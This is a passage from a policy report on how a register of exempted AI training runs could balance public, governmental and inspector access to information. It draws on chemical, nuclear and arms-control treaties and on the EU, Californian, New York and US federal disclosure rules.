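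The Stockholm entry would not work for training runs. If a state registered the medical run in that form, the public would see the state's name, the words "medical models", an expiry date five years away and perhaps "Not provided" in the FLOP column. Five years is long enough for about fifty runs of 35 days. The public could not tell from the entry whether one developer was splitting a large run into four, or whether the government was favouring a particular company.

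The difference comes from what the treaties exempt. The Stockholm Convention permits a continuing use by any number of factories, and the exact quantity in a given month hardly matters. A training run happens once, at one site, for one developer, and the finished model remains after the permission expires. An AI register would therefore need two levels. The first would list exempt activities, much as the Stockholm annexes do, with a date on which each exemption ends unless states renew it. The second would list each run with its size and end date. The medical run, planned for 35 days, could have an end date a few weeks later to allow for breakdowns. Clinical-trial registries, which list individual studies under named sponsors, are a closer model for these entries than the annexes.

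An expert committee could also assess runs, although it would have less to go on than the methyl bromide specialists. Those specialists apply standard presumptions, such as the normal dose for soil, and member states must approve any changes to them in advance. AI negotiators could agree on a standard figure for the share of rated speed that chips reach, which would settle whether the medical run should take 25 days or 44. Estimating how much computation a good medical model needs would be harder. The people who know most about it work for developers, some of them the applicant's competitors, so committee members would have to disclose their interests, as the methyl bromide specialists do. The committee would also have to work much faster. Canada's request took months to assess, and Stockholm extensions take a year, while a developer waiting for permission would have 2,000 expensive chips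 idle.

The quarantine exemption shows the risk of general permissions, such as the presumption of approval in MIRI's draft or the safety-research exemption in Anthropic's waiting period. Developers would have a strong incentive to describe their work so that it qualified. If such exemptions stay, developers should at least report the computation they use under them, and the granting body should publish the total. The unreported stocks of methyl bromide suggest that states should also have to declare the chips they hold, whether or not they have asked for an exemption.

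Leaving out companies' names, as all these treaties usually do, would protect AI developers less than it protects chemical firms. South Africa can hide a car maker among several applicants, but Canada's entry for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island almost identifies the grower. Few developers can assemble thousands of advanced chips, so the size and purpose of a run would often identify the applicant. Rival states could work out the name, so omitting it would mainly inconvenience researchers and smaller competitors.

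The details of a training run can also be more sensitive than the tonnage of a chemical. Japan could publish that it uses about a ton of Dechlorane Plus a year in defence equipment because the figure gives a rival little idea of what the equipment can do. If Japan's defence ministry trained a model with 3×10^24 FLOP, publishing that figure would give a rival a fair idea of how capable the model might be. Arms control declarations protect sensitive information by sending much of the detail to other governments but not to the public.

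## Dividing information among the public, governments and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets its members make small amounts of the most dangerous agents. Armies need them to test gas masks and detectors, and laboratories use some of them in research and medicine. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency, collects detailed declarations about this work and sends inspectors to check them. Other governments receive the declarations, but the public gets very little of this information.

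### Permitted production of chemical warfare agents

The convention puts nerve agents, mustard gas and a few toxins on a list called Schedule 1. A member state may make or keep these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in quantities that those purposes justify. It may never hold more than one tonne in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The rules appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and they become lighter as the quantities shrink:

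| Where a state makes Schedule 1 chemicals | Limit | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility", for any permitted purpose | The national total of one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility, for protective purposes | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes, above 100 g a year |
| Laboratories, for the same civilian purposes | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

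The treaty also limits equipment. At the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than five litres may not hold more than 500 litres in total, and the production line may not run continuously. A state that wanted to make a military stockpile there would have to rebuild the plant first, which inspectors would notice. A register could likewise give each exemption a maximum number of chips as well as a maximum FLOP. This would prevent the medical developer from finishing early on a larger cluster and using the spare weeks for something else.

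The bottom row of the table has a weakness that would also carry over to AI training runs. A hundred laboratories that each made 99 grams would together produce almost 10 kg without filing a declaration. The national limit of one tonne would still cover them, but no inspector would add up their output. The MIRI draft likewise requires no declaration for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

A state must describe a new declared facility at least 180 days before it opens, giving its precise location, an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. At least 90 days before each calendar year, it must declare which chemicals it expects to make there, how much and why. Within 90 days after the year ends, it must declare what it made there, the method and ingredients it used, what it consumed and why, what it shipped and to whom, and how much remained in store.

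Inspectors can therefore compare the forecast and the report with what they find in the building. At the facilities limited to 10 kg, they must also check that the quantities are consistent with the needs of the declared purpose. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test to Japan's whaling, but inspectors apply theirs routinely and on site. The convention gives military work no special treatment. A state must specifically identify the facility that makes agents for protective purposes, and inspectors visit it like any other.

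### Who receives the declarations

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the agency routinely gives every member state the others' initial and annual declarations so that governments can judge one another's compliance. It may publish only general information, if the members so decide, and information that the state concerned agrees to release. Publication is therefore the exception, whereas it is the norm in the Stockholm Convention's register.

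The annex keeps the most sensitive material from other governments as well. Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one facility can stay locked up there. Inspectors may not record things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Inspectors may not pass on what they learn to any state, including their own, even after they leave the job.

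For the information that does leave the site, the policy of the OPCW (2017) sets three levels of classification:

| Level | Harm that disclosure could do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to a state's or company's interests, or to the treaty's credibility | General reports on verification, routine correspondence |
| Protected | "Substantial damage" to the same interests | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
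| Highly Protected | "Serious damage", including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples, site plans, lists of customers |

The state that supplies information chooses its level, so states' own declarations appear as an example at all three levels. The level affects only how carefully recipients must handle a document, so the other members still receive an annual declaration that a state has marked Highly Protected. The policy also forbids states from using confidentiality to conceal a breach of the treaty.

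The public sees much less. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the 24 states that declared Schedule 1 plans for 2026 and the date each one filed. Belgium, Finland and Serbia missed the deadline of 2 October 2025. The list gives no sites, chemicals, quantities or purposes. The OPCW's annual report (2025) adds that inspectors visited 11 Schedule 1 facilities in 2024 and spent 229 inspector-days on them, but it does not break those visits down by country.

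Governments can choose to publish more about themselves. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025* gives 20 August 2025 as the date of Britain's Schedule 1 declaration for 2026, and the OPCW's list has the same date. An outsider can therefore confirm that Britain filed the declaration on time but not what was in it, and the whaling case showed that filing on time proves little.

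The system works reasonably well for chemicals because 193 states belong to the treaty and any of them can raise a complaint. But it leaves citizens dependent on governments that may have reasons to stay quiet. If the medical run appeared in such a register, the public would learn that a state had declared some exempted training and had filed its form in September.

### Nuclear material outside inspection

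The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar duty of secrecy. Under a system called safeguards, its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to bombs. INFCIRC/153, the early-1970s model for safeguards agreements, requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns in its work, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Companies feared at the time that foreign inspectors would pass reactor and fuel technology to competitors, much as AI developers now fear for their training methods.

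The same document makes a much larger concession to secrecy in paragraph 14, which deals with leaving nuclear material for permitted military uses outside safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids these states to make nuclear explosives, but it does not forbid other military uses, such as reactors that drive submarines. According to VCDNP (2023), from a research centre in Vienna, the committee that negotiated the model agreement started from a note by the IAEA's director general that already contained language on this exemption.

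Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to use safeguarded material in a permitted military activity must tell the agency and promise not to make weapons with it. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that sets out, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency does not approve the military activity, and the arrangement cannot require the agency to receive classified information about it.

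No state has yet used the paragraph for submarines, but Brazil and Australia want to. Brazil has been designing a nuclear-powered submarine for decades and in 2022 opened talks with the IAEA on an arrangement. Australia plans to obtain its submarines from the United States and Britain under the three countries' 2021 AUKUS partnership, and it began formal talks with the agency in 2023. By late 2025, neither had submitted a finished arrangement to the agency's Board of Governors. Australia does not expect its first submarine before the early 2030s, so other states still have time to argue over the terms.

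Governments disagree about whether the terms of Australia's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on naval fuel concern only the two parties or everyone. China has pressed for a process open to all IAEA members before any arrangement takes effect. Australia and its partners regard the terms as a matter for Australia and the agency, which would report to its Board. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, also wanted wider consultation. Rauf (2023) describes a "fractious discussion" in the Board in November 2021 and says members missed the chance to consult states and experts on what safeguarding naval fuel would require and whether to close what he calls a loophole. He adds that no navy using highly enriched uranium will let inspectors within ten kilometres of its fleet.

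Even the legal basis is in dispute. The IAEA's director general has inferred from the first two articles of the NPT that states may use safeguarded material for non-explosive military purposes. A commentary in InDepthNews calls his claims extravagant. The text better supports his reading than his critics', because paragraph 14 would have no purpose if the treaty forbade all military uses. The critics' stronger argument is procedural. The first arrangement will set the standard for later ones, and most states will have had no part in it.

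The Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear safeguards agreements suggest two different ways to treat military AI work. Under the Convention, the defence ministry's laboratory is still inspected, and only the public is excluded. Under paragraph 14 of the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, inspectors are excluded too and are told only how much material is involved.

Defence ministries would prefer the second model, but it works poorly for computing. The agency can weigh and analyse uranium that comes back from a submarine, so it can at least check afterwards how much has returned. Chips come back from a classified project looking much as they did before, and the model they trained stays behind. The medical developer's 2,000 chips, running at half their rated speed, could perform about 3×10^25 FLOP in an unmonitored year, enough for ten runs the size of the medical one. If states insisted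 on such an exclusion, its only real limits would be the number of chips and the length of the period, and both would need to be tight.

### Arsenal totals and optional secrecy

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, clearly separated the information governments received from what the public received. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged, twice a year, a database of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with the numbers at each base. They also notified each other when individual weapons moved, and each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The public received three totals for each country. In September 2022, the last time both countries supplied these totals, the United States had 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,549.

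Those totals showed outsiders that both countries claimed to comply, but only the two governments could check each other's claims. The public figures therefore depended on the private exchange. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped supplying data. The United States published its own totals once more that May, without Russian figures. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so neither country now has to give the other, or the public, any figures under it. A register whose public part came from a bilateral exchange could lose its public entries in the same way. The granting body should publish from its own records, so that one state's withdrawal leaves the other entries in place.

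Two other treaties let each government decide whether the public may read its reports. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires yearly reports on exports and imports of conventional weapons. Governments can restrict a report to the treaty's members by ticking a box on the form, without giving a reason. Only a few per cent of the governments that reported on 2015 did this, but roughly three in ten did so in the early 2020s. When either the exporter or the importer in an arms sale restricts its report, the public can no longer check the other's report against it.

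The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so in 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports go only to other members unless a government chooses to publish its own. Very few governments did so in the early 2000s. The United States began publishing in 2010, others followed, and by the early 2020s roughly a third of the reports were public. In a typical year, about half of the members file no report.

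Secrecy thus grew in one treaty and shrank in the other, although governments could choose it freely in both. Habit and the example of other states probably mattered more than the sensitivity of the contents, because neighbouring countries with similar arms purchases have made different choices. If a register let each state decide what to keep secret, outsiders could not tell whether a state had something to hide or its officials were choosing secrecy out of habit. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better by specifying in advance who may read each kind of document.

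### Three tiers for a training run

If negotiators fixed the readership for AI runs in the same way, the information about the medical run might be divided like this:

| Information | Public | Governments in the agreement | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, purpose, permitted FLOP, dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact site, number and serial numbers of the chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computation used | Total, after the run | Weekly figures | Raw records from the chips |
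| Training code, data and copies of the model | No | No | Yes, at the site only |
| Result of inspection | Whether the run kept to its terms | Findings relevant to compliance | Full working notes |

Outsiders can use the information in the public column to dispute claims about a run, and inspectors can settle most of these disputes with the information in theirs. The governments' column lets governments without their own inspectors do some checking. For instance, a government that knows the chips' serial numbers can compare them with chip makers' sales records and check whether the same chips appear in two declarations.

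The middle tier, which shares information with governments, protects less than it may seem to because a state's rivals belong to it. It keeps information from newspapers, companies and countries outside the agreement, but not from other governments that have signed. A document sent to nearly 200 governments will also reach any competent intelligence service. The tier gives developers real protection from domestic competitors, but it gives defence ministries hardly any from foreign rivals, so the ministries' secrets would have to stay with the inspectors.

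States could reduce leaks by sharing the middle tier of information with fewer governments. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a special role in checking compliance, and two governments can keep a secret more easily than 193. But the other states would then have to trust the two countries with the strongest interest in obtaining exemptions. The chemical weapons treaty, which circulates information more widely, is the better precedent for an exemption register, provided that the circulated documents never contain code, data or models.

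Inspectors also need a way to turn what they see into findings they can share. For a training run, they could use what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. The data centre records everything its chips do, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

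The medical run, for example, uses 2,000 chips for 35 days, or 70,000 chip-days. Suppose the chips stay switched on at the site for 60 days, or 120,000 chip-days. The other 50,000 chip-days would be enough for about 2×10^24 FLOP, twice the limit at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. The developer would have to explain more than half of them to bring the unexplained remainder below that limit. Inspectors could report to governments that it had done so without revealing anything about the medical data.

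Confirming the record is the hard part. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, but they call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Most of the technical methods in their review still need years of research. A developer could also spread one run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to visit fairly small data centres too. Until those methods are ready, Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors more access, since examining the building and equipment in person can often make up for missing technology.

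### Rival inspectors inside the laboratory

Two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, proposed the strongest version of that answer in August 2026. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) calls it Whole-Lab Inspection. American inspectors would work inside China's leading AI companies, and Chinese inspectors inside the American ones. They would have physical access to offices and data centres, could question employees, and could read but not change the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI systems, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside, would search this material for signs of a violation and pass them to the inspectors.

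Choussat and Khoja reply to sceptics who think a slowdown must wait for monitoring devices that reveal only whether the rules are being followed. The sceptics note that a government could defeat today's devices, for example by extracting the secret keys that identify a chip. Choussat and Khoja accept that the devices are not ready, but argue that human inspectors make them unnecessary. They write that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment, so companies would mainly have to share access to existing systems.

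Inspections would close the largest gap in a public register of exempted runs. If the medical developer departed from its stated purpose midway, inspectors with access to the data and the engineers' messages would probably notice within days. Choussat and Khoja expect inspectors to check whether post-training data are aimed at coding, computer use or medical diagnosis, and suggest that states could permit some fields, including medicine, and restrict others.

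Developers would mainly object that they could lose trade secrets to a rival state. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway, because employees change jobs and publish research, companies share breakthroughs widely on internal channels, and foreign governments can hack networks or bribe staff. That is partly persuasive, but stealing is slow and uncertain, and a thief may not know which of a thousand experiments mattered, while an inspector who can read the work logs can find out. Inspectors who carried more efficient training methods home could also undermine the moratorium, because the agreed threshold would become less restrictive in both countries.

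The proposal relies on nuclear arms control as a precedent. Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, but the treaty's procedures let the host cover the warheads to hide their design. The equivalent for AI would be a visit to count chips and read power meters. Reading a company's messages and code is closer to letting inspectors work inside the other country's weapons laboratories, which neither country ever allowed.

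The chemical inspectors offer a compromise. They see sensitive material, but they work for an international agency, sign secrecy agreements and are barred from reporting to their own governments. Choussat and Khoja's inspectors would work for the rival government, which has the most to lose from cheating. That makes them harder to deceive or pressure but more likely to steal secrets. Exempted runs could have both kinds. Agency inspectors could handle a run like the medical one, which is modest in size and has an ordinary civilian developer, while rival inspectors could be reserved for the few companies able to train frontier models.

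Neither kind would inform the public by itself. The United States and China could each be satisfied that the other was following the rules while a neighbouring country or a newspaper learned nothing. Each inspection team should therefore have to confirm publicly that every exempted run it found at a site matched an entry in the register. This statement would reveal no code, and an unlisted run could stay hidden only if both teams signed a false one.

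Inspectors can read the logs only of laboratories they know about, so hidden sites remain the weak point. Choussat and Khoja would require chip makers to hand over their production and sales records, so that the totals could be compared with the chips at declared sites. Satellite images and electricity data would provide a further check. They also accept that either country could later withdraw its consent, in which case they would rely on export controls and sabotage to slow that country down. Inspections can stop long before a treaty ends, as they did under New START.

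### Listing a classified run

Some states would want exemptions for military or intelligence models and would refuse to describe them in public. Suppose that a defence ministry trains a model with the same 3×10^24 FLOP as the medical developer. The register could list the run in three ways:

| Listing | What the public learns | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Full entry | State, ministry, purpose, size and dates | Code, data and the finished model |
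| Blank numbered entry | That a classified run exists, and when it was approved and will end | Purpose, size and developer, and perhaps the state |
| Yearly total | How many classified runs the granting body approved | All of that, as well as the date of each approval and the share of each state |

Requiring full public entries would tempt ministries to lie. A government that had to publish a purpose might falsely call its run medical or scientific, and outsiders could not detect the lie. An entry that openly withholds the purpose would not mislead anyone. Few states would agree to publish the FLOP used to train a military model in any case.

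The OPCW has already used a blank entry to withhold a state's name. Eight states declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, and one of them asked the agency to treat its name as highly protected information. The OPCW's annual report lists it as "a State Party" alongside the seven named countries and counts its weapons in the published total of about 72,304 tonnes. Governments could read the full declaration, and inspectors verified that the state had destroyed its stock. But specialists have long identified the country as South Korea. Few countries can train large models for their armed forces, so a blank entry in an AI register might not hide the state's identity for long either.

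Even a blank entry with only a number and a date gives journalists and members of parliament something definite to ask about, and it records when the decision was made. If the US Energy Department had published blank entries for its Saudi approvals, with the country and the date, readers would have seen that one came soon after Khashoggi's killing. Without the country, they would have seen only that the department had approved something on that date. A blank entry should therefore name the country unless there is an exceptional reason to omit it.

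The register must also number all entries, open and classified, in one sequence without gaps. If entry 46 is a medical run and entry 48 is a climate model, there must be an entry 47, and an official who later deletes it leaves a visible gap. Numbering does not reveal approvals that officials never recorded, so inspectors still have to look for those.

A yearly total conceals the most, but it may still reveal something meant to stay secret. Suppose the public entries for a year add up to 2×10^25 FLOP and the granting body reports 2.3×10^25 for all exempted runs. If there was only one classified run, anyone can subtract and learn that it used 3×10^24 FLOP, but not when it took place or which state ran it. The body could avoid disclosing the run's size by publishing a count of classified runs and a broad range for their combined size, or by adding up several years when there are few runs. Totals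 are useful alongside blank entries, but replacing the entries with totals would repeat the fault of the Energy Department's yearly reports to Congress.

Secrecy also affects who decides on an exemption. Under paragraph 14, the IAEA agrees only to dates and reporting, because it is not allowed to know what the submarine is for. A granting body in that position could not judge whether a military run needed 3×10^24 FLOP or deserved an exemption at all, so the state would in effect grant itself the exemption, as Japan did with its whaling permits. Some members of the body would need clearance to read the full application, even if the others saw only the FLOP figure.

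States could also limit the damage by capping the computation each of them may use in classified runs in a year, whatever the runs' purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit works in a similar way. It covers agents for military protection as well as for medicine, and inspectors can check the amount without judging any particular experiment. A cap on computation would discourage ministries from sponsoring civilian companies' runs to keep them off the public list, because every sponsored run would use up part of the ministry's own allowance.

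## Judging companies' claims of secrecy

Companies will ask for a different kind of secrecy than defence ministries do. A medical developer has little reason to hide the whole run, since it wants customers and investors to know about the model. It will instead ask the granting body to leave out the parts of its entry that competitors could use. Some of these claims will be justified, but officials who accept all of them risk repeating the mistake of the Saudi nuclear approvals, where the dates were withheld along with the technology at the companies' request.

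### What a competitor could use

Maienza explains in *Trade Secrets in the AI Era* that the competitive edge of an AI system often lies more in how its developer trained it than in its source code. Developers therefore rely increasingly on trade secrets, alongside or instead of patents. A patent holder publishes an invention in return for a temporary monopoly, while a trade secret has no time limit but lasts only as long as the information stays secret. If the granting body publishes a trade secret by mistake, it cannot undo the harm, but it can later publish information it wrongly withheld. That is a good reason for caution in doubtful cases, though it also gives companies an incentive to present every case as doubtful.

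The facts about a run differ a great deal in value:

| Fact | Use to a competitor | What outsiders can usually find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and how the developer prepared it | High, because a rival could collect or buy the same data | Little |
| Training methods and code | High, because a rival could copy them | Little, apart from research papers |
| Architecture, the model's internal design | Moderate to high | A great deal if the developer releases the parameters, otherwise little |
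| Exact computation | Moderate, because it shows how efficient the methods are | A rough estimate once the model is out |
| Dates | Low after the run, higher before it | Often the approximate period |
| Supplier of the computing | Low | Usually the name |

The value of an exact FLOP figure to a competitor depends on what else the competitor knows. Suppose two medical models do equally well on the same tests, and the second developer, which used 6×10^24 FLOP, learns that the first needed only 3×10^24. It now knows that a method twice as efficient exists, but not what it is. That is useful, but outsiders can often estimate the figure anyway, because anyone who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can work out the total to within a factor of about 1.75, depending on how fast the chips actually ran. The claim that total computation is a vital secret is therefore weak for a finished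 model and stronger for one that nobody outside the company has tested.

### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best measure of what developers choose to reveal. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled it since 2023, and it covers the large general models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a particular fact, and a company gets one point for disclosing it. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computation, 30 concern the model itself and 36 concern its use after release.

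The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for another six from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. The results therefore include information that companies published only because the researchers asked for it.

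The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team replaced 55 indicators, kept nine unchanged and made several others stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30 per cent of those contacted agreeing to submit reports, against 74 per cent a year earlier. But some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported using 6×10^23 FLOP for training, and in 2025 it gave no figure.

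The 2025 edition seems to be the latest. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published on 13 October, still described it as the third in the series, and Stanford's broader AI Index for 2026 repeated the 2025 result, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The scores describe companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before the main European and Californian disclosure duties began, so practice may have improved since.

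Training computation was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. They earned 26 per cent of the available points on it, compared with 69 per cent on how they release models. Nine of the 13 named their computing supplier, but only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation the final training run had used. OpenAI and Anthropic scored on none of the nine computing indicators. DeepSeek withheld its total but disclosed the run's duration and the type and number of chips, which is enough to estimate the total. Wan and colleagues add that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computation reveal the least about it.

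Copyright lawsuits may discourage companies from describing their data, while heavy investment in computing may lead them to treat it as a competitive advantage. Only the second is a reason for trade secrecy. A company that hides its data sources because their owners might sue is protecting itself against liability, and a reviewer should not accept that risk as competitive harm.

Companies also differed greatly. IBM scored on all 34 indicators about what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral scored on none. IBM published a cost of about $10 million for a Granite model, of which $2 million went on the final run. This is limited evidence, because the model was small, IBM's customers are other businesses, and a frontier developer has more to lose. Still, the examples of IBM and Writer make it hard to argue that no company could publish its FLOP and stay in business.

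Whether security justifies withholding a fact depends on how much detail would be published. Eight companies described how they protect their models against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing other information. Wan and colleagues think that describing these protections in the detail the Index requires does little or no harm to security. A reviewer asked to withhold a fact should therefore consider whether a less detailed version would be safe to publish.

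### What current rules let companies withhold

Of the rules now in force, those in the EU AI Act come closest to requiring developers to declare training runs in advance. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for possible harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets that threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, so the Commission could learn of a run before it ends. The developer may argue in its notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

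The Commission must also publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, according to *Article 52.6* on myctrl.tools. It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, 16 months after the duties on developers took effect. Even a complete list would give outsiders little to check, because the article does not mention FLOP or dates and a model may come from several runs.

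Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe how the Act divides information by audience. Authorities can obtain technical documentation, companies that build on a model get the information they need to do so, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The FLOP total and training time are in the technical documentation, so the public learns something about the data but nothing about the computation. An exemption register needs nearly the opposite, because outsiders would check a run's size and dates and could leave its data to inspectors. The Act's public summary covers data partly to let copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work.

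Many developers ignored even that duty at first. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance. It dates the requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Both dates are within a month of 2 August, when the Office gained its enforcement powers. These powers include demanding documents, testing models and imposing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office also sent questions about safety and security, but the Commission has not named the companies that received them.

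Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep what they learn confidential. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* lists the interests they must protect, including trade secrets, source code and national security, as well as the enforcement of the Act itself through inspections and audits. A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can often block access just by asserting confidentiality, while regulators must meet a standard of strict necessity that the Act leaves undefined. The second point is overstated, because the words "strictly necessary" in Article 78 limit what authorities may request, not what they may publish.

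A developer that wants the Commission to reconsider its designation of a model must give "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to Hannes Snellman's copy of the EU AI Act. Article 78 contains no similar requirement for a developer that wants secrecy. It does let the Commission and national authorities share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. European officials could use that provision to pass information to other governments in a moratorium, but not to the public.

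California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more of the burden of justifying secrecy on companies. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe in the published version what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

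Readers can see that something is missing and compare the company's reasons with those of other companies. But the company first decides for itself what to withhold, and nobody has to review that decision before publication. Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious safety incidents, and large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Journalists cannot obtain either through a public-records request, because both are exempt. The state is to publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027. The law does not require any developer to publish the FLOP or the dates of a training run.

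New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds a requirement that large developers file a statement identifying the company and its owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must also publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, much as in California. From these filings, officials would know which companies train very large models but would not learn about any particular run.

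The US federal government once planned to ask companies about particular training runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from any company that expected, within six months, to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or to obtain a computing cluster faster than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. The Bureau would have asked these companies about training, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. The answers would have gone only to the government, under the confidentiality rules of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry.

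The Bureau never finalized the proposal, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. No compulsory federal reporting appears to have replaced it. In December 2025 Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could remove California's and New York's rules without necessarily matching them. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not restore compulsory reporting.

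| Rule | Who must report what | Who sees it | What companies can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models: technical documentation and a summary of training content; above 10^25 FLOP, notification within two weeks | AI Office; the public sees the summary and should see a list of models | Trade secrets, source code and security matters, with no set test |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP: reports on new models and incidents; large ones also safety frameworks and summaries of internal risks | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the state sees the rest | Trade secrets and security matters, with a published justification |
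| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar reports, and registration of large developers | Much as in California; registration goes to the state | Much as in California |
| Commerce proposal of 2024, never in force | Developers planning runs above 10^26 FLOP or very large clusters: quarterly reports and answers to questions | Federal government | Everything, as far as the public is concerned |

None of these rules would have made the medical run visible. At 3×10^24 FLOP, it is about a third of the EU's notification threshold and a thirtieth of the American thresholds. If the medical model could also handle general tasks, its developer would have to give the EU a summary of the training data. A register with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would reach many developers that have never had to justify secrecy. Some of them will be small companies without lawyers to handle such claims, so the procedure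 has to be simple enough for them to follow.

### Secrecy claims under American chemical law

The United States has tried both approaches under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Chemical companies must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about the substances they make, and may claim parts of it as confidential. For forty years they seldom had to explain a claim when they made it, and claims did not expire. The Government Accountability Office found in 2005 that about 95 per cent of companies' notices for new chemicals contained some information marked confidential. The EPA suspected that some claims were unjustified, but it challenged only about 14 a year because each challenge took so much staff time.

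Congress reformed the law in June 2016. A company must now certify that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that nobody could easily discover the information by taking the product apart. It must give written reasons for most claims when it files them.

| | Before the 2016 reform | After it |
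|---|---|---|
| Reasons at the time of filing | Seldom required | Required for most claims |
| Length of protection | Indefinite | Ten years for most claims, renewable with fresh reasons |
| Review by the EPA | About 14 challenges a year | Most claims for a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others, normally within 90 days |
| Chemicals with a secret identity | About 17,000 of 83,000 on the national list, around 2010 | 7,757 of 40,655 in active use, February 2019 |

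In the last row, the number of secret identities fell by more than half, but so did the number of chemicals counted, because the EPA had separated those in active use from those no longer on the market. The secret share barely changed, from about 20 per cent to 19 per cent. By early 2019 companies had renewed their old claims and the EPA had yet to review most of them, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the new test works. The first claims filed under the reform reached their ten-year limit only in June 2026.

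The reform is more useful as a model for how companies make claims. A company that hides a chemical's exact identity must supply a generic name that still describes its structure, so that readers know roughly what kind of substance it is. Health and safety studies get little protection. Companies need not justify in writing their claims for some information, such as details of manufacturing processes and the names of customers, which saves officials from arguing over claims they would nearly always accept. A register could likewise exempt training code and copies of the model from written justification.

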